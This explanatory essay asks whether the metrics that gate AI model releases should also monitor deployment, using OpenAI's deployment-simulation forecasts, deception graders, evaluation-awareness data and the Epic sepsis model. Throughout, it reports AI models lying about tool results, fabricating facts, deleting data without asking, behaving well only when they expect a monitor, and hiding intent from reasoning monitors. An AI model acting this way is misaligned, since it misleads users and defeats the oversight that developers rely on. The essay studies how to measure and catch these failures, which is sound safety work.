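# Should the metrics that gate AI releases also be used to monitor deployment?

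## What are release gates and deployment monitors, and what makes two metrics the same?

A release gate is a measurement whose result can block or allow the release of an AI model or an update. A deployment monitor is a measurement of a system in real use, used to detect failures or change. A developer can use the same metrics for both or use separate ones. The choice depends partly on what counts as the same metric, because two measurements can agree in some respects and differ in others.

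### From training to release

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. This first stage of training produces a base model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Reward signals are metrics, so metrics shape the model before anyone decides whether to release it.

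The finished candidate then goes through several checks. OpenAI runs offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and report anything that seems off. Safety evaluations mainly test whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but they also test how the model answers when someone raises suicide or a health problem. OpenAI also tests its most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company try to provoke failures, which is called red teaming. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test in which it gives the candidate to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those for the current model.

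Only some of these checks were gates in the spring of 2025. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but OpenAI mostly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. Good test results could also outweigh expert testers' impressions. This happened with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users. OpenAI then committed to treating deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. A test can therefore become a gate without any change to its questions or scoring.

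A model also passes through the gate more than once. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, each with new training after the base-model stage. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page has two entries for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI gates internal use too. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI was therefore monitoring Astra in internal use before releasing it to the public.

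### What developers measure after release

The fullest official US account of deployment monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines the post-deployment period as starting once a system is in at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not. It gives two main reasons why testing before release is not enough. Controlled tests leave out most of the variety of real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

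From three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, take up the same six and supply many of the examples here:

- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended, for instance whether accuracy falls as users' requests change.
- Operational monitoring covers the infrastructure: uptime, logging, the flow of data between components.
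- Human factors monitoring deals with the interaction between people and the system, including whether users trust its output too readily.
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring follows wide downstream effects, such as discriminatory outcomes across a population.

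The boundaries between categories are loose, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot that invents a search result has malfunctioned and also misled the person relying on it. The choice between shared and separate metrics matters most for functionality and security, where developers already have many pre-release tests they could carry over, and less for effects on whole populations, which developers can hardly reproduce in a laboratory. Even within a category, it is often unclear what to monitor and how, as participants in the NIST workshops complained.

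An A/B test is both a monitor and a gate. It counts as a monitor because its data come from real users talking to the candidate, which by NIST's definition is already in partial operation. The result also helps the developer decide whether to launch, which makes the test a gate.

### The parts of a metric

Five things can vary between measurements. The construct is the property that a metric should capture, such as honesty or coding skill. The instrument is the means of measuring it: the test items, the grader (a person or model that scores outputs) and the scoring rule. The input data are whatever the model responds to. In a fixed test these are the test items, but in live traffic users supply them, so the instrument consists of the grader, the scoring rule and a method for sampling conversations. The threshold is the score at which somebody acts, by holding back a launch or opening an investigation.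 The fifth is who runs the measurement and what access they have.

A shared metric is one that a developer measures with the same instrument before and after release. A held-out monitor is a measure whose results nobody uses to train, tune or choose the model it checks.

Chatbots can call on tools such as a web browser, and they sometimes deceive users by misstating a tool's output or inventing results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, track this failure at OpenAI under the name "Lying About Tools". To forecast the rate for GPT-5.4, they took users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grader, which was a language model with fixed instructions, then labelled each reply with access to GPT-5.4's written reasoning. The forecast was 198.2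 cases per 100,000 replies. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real GPT-5.4 traffic and found 206.8. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 65.0, so the simulation had forecast a roughly threefold rise.

Here the construct, the grader and the scoring rule stayed fixed while the input data changed, which makes this a shared metric. However, the team revised its simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, so the forecast was made without the outcome data but was not the one available on launch day. The agreement was also much worse for a related category, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues count this category separately, although it is also a deception about tools, so the reported rate depends on which behaviours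 a developer includes in the construct.

OpenAI also measures deception in quite different ways. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, describes a test called Browsing Broken Tools, which poses questions that require browsing while every call to the browsing tool returns an error. The card also reports a deception rate for production traffic, measured by automated monitoring of the model's reasoning during A/B tests before release. For the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, the three measurements are as follows.

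| Measurement | What counts as a failure | Input data | Rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing Broken Tools | A deceptive answer when browsing fails | Test questions with a disabled tool | 9.1% |
| Production traffic deception | Several kinds, including false tool reports, fabricated facts and claims of background work | Conversations from A/B tests before release | 1.6% |
| Lying About Tools | Misstated tool outputs or invented results | Ordinary ChatGPT conversations after release | 0.065% |

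The top figure is about 140 times the bottom one, but both can be right because they are rates over different sets of replies. The broken-tools test measures how often the model fails when the tool is broken, while Lying About Tools measures a rate across all sampled replies, in most of which the tool presumably worked or never came up. A developer that used the first as its gate and the second as its monitor could truthfully say it measured honesty about tools at both stages, but the difference between the two rates would not be meaningful.

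The measurements can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that deception in production traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, while the broken-tools rate barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.1%. On questions about an image that testers had removed, with strict rules for the format of the answer, the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI traced part of that rise to prompts that demanded a specific format, such as a single integer, which the model followed instead of admitting that it saw no image. A better grader would not settle whether this is deception or excessive obedience, because the dispute is about the construct, that is, what counts as deception.

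A metric can change while its name stays the same. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, so readers should generally not compare scores in older cards with the newest ones. OpenAI also cautions that error rates on its hard test sets, which it built from cases that earlier models handled badly, do not represent average traffic. A limit of one failure in a hundred might suit such a set but be far too lax for ordinary conversations, so developers cannot simply reuse a release gate's threshold when they monitor deployment with the same metric.

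Who does the measuring matters because their access limits which metrics they can use. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a company's own teams can inspect a model's internals and training data, while outside researchers usually see only inputs and outputs. The grader for Lying About Tools depends on the model's reasoning, which OpenAI does not publish in raw form. Williams and colleagues approximated an outsider's position by running their method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the misalignment categories, their forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so outsiders may be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect, at least for these behaviours.

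### One measurement throughout, or a separate one

The case for using the same metric before and after release is that people can check the developer's forecasts. Suppose a developer predicts before release that its model will misreport tool results in about 200 of every 100,000 replies, and a different grader later finds 400. Nobody can tell whether the model is worse than predicted or the new grader is stricter. If the developer uses the same grader and scoring rule both times, most of the remaining explanations are about differences between testing and use, such as users asking for different things or a test setting that did not match the product. Williams and colleagues want developers to publish such forecasts in system cards along with the later results, so that outsiders can judge how accurate the forecasts are.

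Besides tracking the shared metric after release, the researchers search the traffic for kinds of failure missing from their frozen list, because a fixed set of graders can count only failures that someone has already defined. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's shorter account of the method, gives the method's lower limit as about one failure in 200,000 messages and leaves rarer failures to red teaming and targeted tests.

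One argument for a separate deployment measure is that development can raise a metric's score without a matching gain in the construct. This can happen when a developer trains a model on the metric, chooses among candidates by it, or keeps patching until the score passes. Goodhart's law describes this tendency of a measure to stop tracking its construct once it becomes a target. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example in which training and testing were similar. OpenAI gave the model tasks with disabled tools, rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish, and then tested it on broken browsing tools. The deception rate was 11%, against 61% for the earlier model o3. The test results could reflect either a general gain in honesty or a habit tied to error messages. On conversations representative of real use, a separate monitor of the models' reasoning flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's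 responses and 4.8% of o3's. Some of the gain seems to have carried over, but the proportional drop was smaller, and the monitor covers a broader range of deception.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material such as an email so that the model will obey them. Both GPT-5.2 tests for it used portions of the training data, and OpenAI notes that they therefore do not show how the model would handle new attacks. Rerunning them after release would not show this either.

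A shared grader also makes the same errors at both stages. OpenAI estimated that its reasoning monitor for GPT-5 caught 84% of the deceptive conversations in a validation set and missed 16%. If the monitor reliably misses certain kinds of deception before launch, it will also miss them afterwards, so the two measurements will agree despite the error.

Keeping a measure separate from model development takes continuing restraint. For Astra, OpenAI drew half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data. That protects the test from training, but a company could still use the score to choose between candidate models. Monitoring after release has a similar problem. Rao and colleagues want its findings to inform system design and pre-release testing, which is much of the reason to monitor.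 Once developers use the findings that way, the measure is no longer held out for the next model.

The two positions therefore disagree about how much optimisation pressure a score has been under, meaning how hard training, selection and repeated fixing have pushed the model towards it. The match between 198.2 and 206.8 is good evidence that the forecast was sound if nobody trained or selected GPT-5.4 against the grader for Lying About Tools, but if the grader's verdicts had been used as a reward, it would show only that the model satisfied the grader about equally often in both places.

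## What is gained by running the same measurement before and after release?

Using the same metric before and after release rules out a change of metric as the reason for any difference between the two results. This makes pre-release forecasts checkable and helps detect drift, which is change after release in the inputs, the system or its behaviour.

### How a change of grader can imitate or hide drift

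Suppose a chatbot deceives its users in 100 of every 100,000 replies. Before release, the developer uses a grader that catches 84% of these cases and raises no false alarms, so the developer records 84 cases per 100,000 replies. After release, the developer switches to a cheaper grader that catches 60%, also with no false alarms. If the chatbot's behaviour has not changed, the recorded rate falls to 60, and deception seems to have dropped by more than a quarter. If deception has actually risen to 140 cases per 100,000, the new grader catches 84 of them, and the developer sees no change.

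In general, let p be the true rate of failure, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate m is then

m = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Suppose the grader flags a share s of bad replies and a share f of good ones. If s and f stay the same after release, the difference between the two measured failure rates is (s − f) times the difference between the true rates. As long as s is greater than f, the developer can tell whether failures have become more or less common without knowing either value, even though the measured rates themselves may be wrong. If the developer used different graders before and after release, it would need to know the error rates of both to make this comparison.

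When developers have to replace a grader, they can keep the results comparable by rerunning older models with the new one. Williams and colleagues did this when they compared GPT-5 with its successors, because OpenAI's graders had changed since the original GPT-5 card. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the model's card.

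### Deployment Simulation step by step

The forecast for Lying About Tools came from a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample real conversations. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off there.
2. Regenerate the next reply with the candidate model, in a setting that resembles the product as closely as possible. The researchers simulate only one reply per conversation, because simulating several did not noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.
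3. Audit the new replies. An automated pipeline searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Freeze the graders and forecast. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the grader's instructions for each category. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Rerun the graders after release on real conversations with the new model.

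Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine covered deception and other misaligned behaviour, including statements by the model that it was under evaluation. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, was the grader throughout. The results cover a large part of ordinary chat but not all uses of the models, because the sample excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data for model improvement.

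The GPT-5.4 forecasts come from a version of the simulation revised after the release. The team had publicly registered an earlier set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It registered the revised set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

The evidence for the audit in step 3 is limited but encouraging. Calculator hacking, in which a model passes off browser calculations as searches, first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's deployment, the audit found the behaviour, so it would have been caught before release. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and it was fairly common, so the result says little about whether the audit would detect rarer kinds.

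### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, a set of cases that were hard for earlier models, which OpenAI already uses for launch decisions. The other was to assume that each failure would be as common with the new model as with the old one.

Challenging Prompts cover only disallowed content. Over three successive releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The usual tests were misleading for violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on those tests rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

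The gap between 12 and 7 somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the tests found no failures in any model and so could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10. The two methods also used different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a shared grader.

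Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.4's failure rates range from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, and forecasts that got only the order of magnitude right would still correlate well over that range.

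| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted a rise in lying about tools and a fall in needless requests for confirmation. It also predicted that the share of replies with fabricated facts would fall by about half, but that share rose, so a developer would have done better to assume no change.

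Williams and colleagues' main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict failure rates better overall than assuming they would stay the same. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures they later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), so the hypothesis was not supported. Many failures were about as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2, which makes "no change" hard to beat, and the simulation also seems to have a consistent bias. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to foresee large changes, but they cannot know in advance which categories will have them.

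The forecasts from before the release were weaker still. The March 6 set did not significantly outperform either unchanged rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The simulation did outperform Challenging Prompts in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after they had seen the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmation. The study provides good evidence that simulation can detect large changes that the usual tests miss. It has not yet shown that a developer would forecast better at launch by running the simulation than by assuming that rates will stay the same.

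### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in real use as predicted. The forecast was also well below GPT-5.2's rate, so it suggested that the behavior was disappearing when its rate had more than tripled.

Such an error could have come from the conversations, because GPT-5.4's users might have asked for different things from the GPT-5.2 users whose conversations went into the simulation. It could also have come from the simulation, if the model behaved differently there than in the product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time on conversations from its own deployment. They could then make two comparisons:

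- Between the new simulation and real use, the model, the source of the conversations and the grader were the same. Any systematic gap had to come from the simulated environment.
- Between the new simulation and the original forecast, the model, the environment and the grader were the same. The difference showed the effect of using older conversations.

In the categories with the largest errors, including calculator hacking, the error came mainly from the environment. If the environment had been perfectly faithful, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

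This diagnosis depended on using the same grader before and after release. If a different grader had scored production traffic, the first comparison would not have isolated the effect of the environment. A shared metric can therefore be useful even when the forecast is badly wrong, because the developer can see the error and work out its cause.

Tool use is harder to match between testing and deployment than software is. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact servers, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and asked a judge model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated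 session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When OpenAI used the method for Astra, the figure was 42.6%, so developers have to check the simulation's realism again for each model.

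### Telling drift from ordinary fluctuation

After release, a developer can keep running the same graders every week to watch for drift, but the results vary even when the graders stay the same. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it did between models. The difference between models was larger only for the most changeable categories. OpenAI had altered system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) and made other adjustments during these deployments, so some of the weekly variation may have reflected real changes in the product.

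One reading before release and one after can mislead even if the grader is the same. If a rate usually swings by a factor of 1.5 over two months, a rise of that size after a launch is weak evidence against the new model. The developer needs a series of readings taken the same way to learn the normal variation, and must start a new series whenever the grader changes. Weekly swings also affect forecasting. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

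Changes in the rate of rare failures are also hard to detect. The reasoning behind 2.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies included a statement that the model was in an evaluation. A sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about 15 such cases, and chance alone would typically move that count by about four in either direction. A rise of a quarter would also add about four cases, so a developer would need a much larger sample or a much longer period of monitoring to notice it.

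### When models recognise the test

A grader can give different results in testing and deployment because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test, or for its stated belief that it is being tested. In one example from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a version of the reasoning model o3 from before safety training was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that a monitor would see this, and decided to comply. A grader would rightly pass that answer. If the model later believed nobody was watching, it might break the rule, and the same grader would rightly fail it. The failure rate would then differ between testing and deployment even though neither the model nor the grader had changed.

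To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggests it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

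A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The detector classified nearly all the problems from a mathematics competition as tests, but GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test while solving them, and awareness of a test was unlikely to change how it did the mathematics. Test awareness is a greater concern in tests of scheming, which check whether a model will deceive or sabotage in pursuit of a goal. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of those cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

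A developer that wants its gate to predict behaviour in use therefore needs realistic inputs as well as the same grader. The near-identical figures for real and simulated chat are the best evidence that Deployment Simulation provides realistic inputs, but they come from one model. The results for Astra are less reassuring. OpenAI ran Astra through 54,218 simulated coding tasks from staff, and Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The simulated tools may have contained clues that the tasks were not real, or Astra may be better at noticing such clues.

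OpenAI used the simulation as part of its case that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion of a test, the reduction was slightly larger, at about 57%. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain the improvement, though the calculation cannot rule out an effect from unvoiced suspicion. Evaluation awareness is a much bigger problem in conventional tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced it in 41.1% to 50.6% of runs, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

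### Replacing private conversations with public ones

Williams and colleagues approximated an outsider's position using WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers received free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44 across all tracked categories, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Conversations that are two to three years old still have some value for forecasting, though a developer can do better with its own traffic.

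The forecasts were least accurate where use has changed most. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six categories most closely tied to agents and tool use, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges without tools, so the candidate models had few opportunities to fail in these ways. Using the same grader did not correct for the difference between these conversations and how the product is now used.

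### The Epic sepsis model

Some years earlier, hospitals faced a gap between a developer's figures and the results in practice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

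Epic and outside researchers reported the accuracy of Epic's sepsis prediction model with the same statistic, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. A University of Michigan team then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found 0.65. Single sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

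The gap was hard to explain away because both evaluations reported the same statistic, AUROC. At the alert threshold that the Michigan team used, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In a statement that Healthcare IT News quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold with fewer false alarms would suit attending physicians and nurses. This is a fair response to the 12% figure, since raising the threshold should make the alerts more reliable, although the model would miss more cases. But it does not explain the drop in AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds.

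However, Epic's and Michigan's measurements were only partly the same, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's report *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins and that Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. The gap may therefore reflect both the difference in definitions and the model's weakness at new hospitals, and the AUROC figures alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

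A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 with the one common in clinical research, and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. A hospital that approved the model using the quality-reporting definition and monitored it using the surveillance definition would see the AUROC fall by 0.09, even if neither the model nor the patients had changed. The gap between Epic's range and Michigan's result was 0.13 to 0.20, so a difference in definition could plausibly explain much of it, though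 the study involved a different version of the model and different hospitals. Dutta and colleagues also tracked accuracy weekly for nearly six months with the model and the definitions fixed, and found no drift.

Two statistics with the same name can also differ in how predictions are scored. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at four health systems. At Michigan, scoring each hospital stay as a whole gave an AUROC of 0.82, while scoring every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours gave 0.75. A developer could report the first figure and a hospital could monitor the second, both under the name AUROC.

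Wong and colleagues avoided these problems by scoring both versions on the same patients with the same definition. Each hospital ran the old model silently in the background while the new one triggered the alerts. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four systems and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92, with the new version doing better at every site. Comparing the new results with Michigan's 0.63 from 2021 would have mixed the improvement in the model with differences in method and patients. The researchers also suggest why Epic's original figures were so much better than outside results. For instance, the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and doctors usually order antibiotics once they already suspect an infection.

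### When the forecast and the check share a blind spot

The formula at the start of this section assumes that a grader's catch rate, s, stays the same as long as the grader does, but s can also change when the model changes. OpenAI's graders for deception often depend on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. There are already signs of this in the Astra card, where OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information about its misbehaviour. The same grader could therefore record less deception for Astra even if the two models deceived users equally often.

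Even if the catch rate stays the same, the forecast and the later check both miss whatever the grader misses, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect. A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Sheahan and Carroll used a GPT-5-series model to judge replies from 15 models by four companies, and worried that it might favour other OpenAI models. When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, the ranking hardly changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges may agree only because they have the same preferences and overlook the same failures.

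## How does a metric lose its meaning once releases depend on it?

The harder developers optimise for a release metric, the less reliably its score reflects what it is meant to measure. Training a model on a grader's verdicts applies far more optimisation pressure than choosing among a few finished models, which applies little.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, but the idea now covers almost any target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it. In a model release, they might work as follows:

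- Regressional Goodhart: a metric reflects the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky noise. If a developer releases the best scorer among ten similar candidates, part of its lead is probably chance.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old link between metric and goal no longer holds. Suppose a grader has learned from ordinary replies that longer ones are usually better. A model trained on its verdicts may write far longer replies than the grader ever saw in training, and score well even though the extra length no longer helps.
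- Causal Goodhart: an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal. Suppose models that tell users to see a doctor also tend to give safer medical advice. A developer could train a model to add that sentence to every reply, which would raise its score on a test for the sentence but leave the advice as it was.
- Adversarial Goodhart: someone with different goals exploits the metric. Staff whose bonuses depend on passing the gate might choose favourable test settings, or a model might behave well only because it recognises the test.

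The adversarial form includes the "cobra effect", named after a story in which authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story with some caution, but the incentive problem it illustrates is real.

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but a larger test reduces it. The other forms need different remedies. For example, using ten times as many test items would not correct a grader's bias toward long replies.

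### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, each with a true pass rate of 90%, and gives them all a 400-item test. The choice of items gives each score a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer should expect the top scorer to get about 90 + 1.54 × 1.5 = 92.3%. If its pass rate in deployment is 90%, the fall of 2.3 points doesn't indicate drift, because its true pass rate was 90% when it was tested. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

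Rerunning the same 400 items after release would not reveal the problem, because the winner was lucky with those particular items and would probably score about 92.3% on them again. The developer needs new items or real traffic to see the true rate.

The 2.3-point figure assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. But versions of one model tend to fail on the same items, and this shared error raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't help any one candidate win. If half the error variance is shared, the expected excess falls to about 1.6 points. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring versions, and found that about half of the noise in the measured gains was common to all the candidates in a round.

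Candidates usually differ in quality too. If their true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the test's independent error, half of the winner's lead is real. The developer would expect the winner to score about 93.3% and have a true rate of about 91.6%. The winner is then better than the average candidate, but its score is still too high.

A pass mark can inflate scores even with a single candidate. Suppose the gate requires 90%, a model's true rate is 88.5%, and the standard error is 1.5 points. The model has about a 16% chance of passing, and if it passes, its score will average about 90.8%. Hu and Tang derive the general result that when a candidate's true rate is one standard error below the pass mark, a passing score overstates that rate by about 1.53 standard errors on average.

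This effect can matter in public rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two systems tied for first at 79.2%. By repeatedly resampling the tasks and reranking the systems, the researchers estimated that the winning score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the estimated error. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated error in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent this error, because it comes from chance in the choice of tasks.

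The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. In the example with ten equal candidates, reducing it from 2.3 points to 0.5 would take about 8,500 items. Choosing the winner on one set of items and estimating its score on another requires fewer. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the shortlist of candidates before this final evaluation, so that the new items cannot influence the search. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 new items were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

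Testing on new items corrects for luck but not for every kind of error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, a 2026 paper on choosing treatments with predictive models, constructs a case in which the predicted benefit does not exist even though the analyst has split the data properly. The model is accurate on average, but it favours a treatment for which data are sparse and its predictions are poor. A release gate has a similar weakness if optimisation pushes a model towards replies that the grader scores inaccurately. Scoring new questions with the same grader would repeat the error.

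### Filtering with a test or training on it

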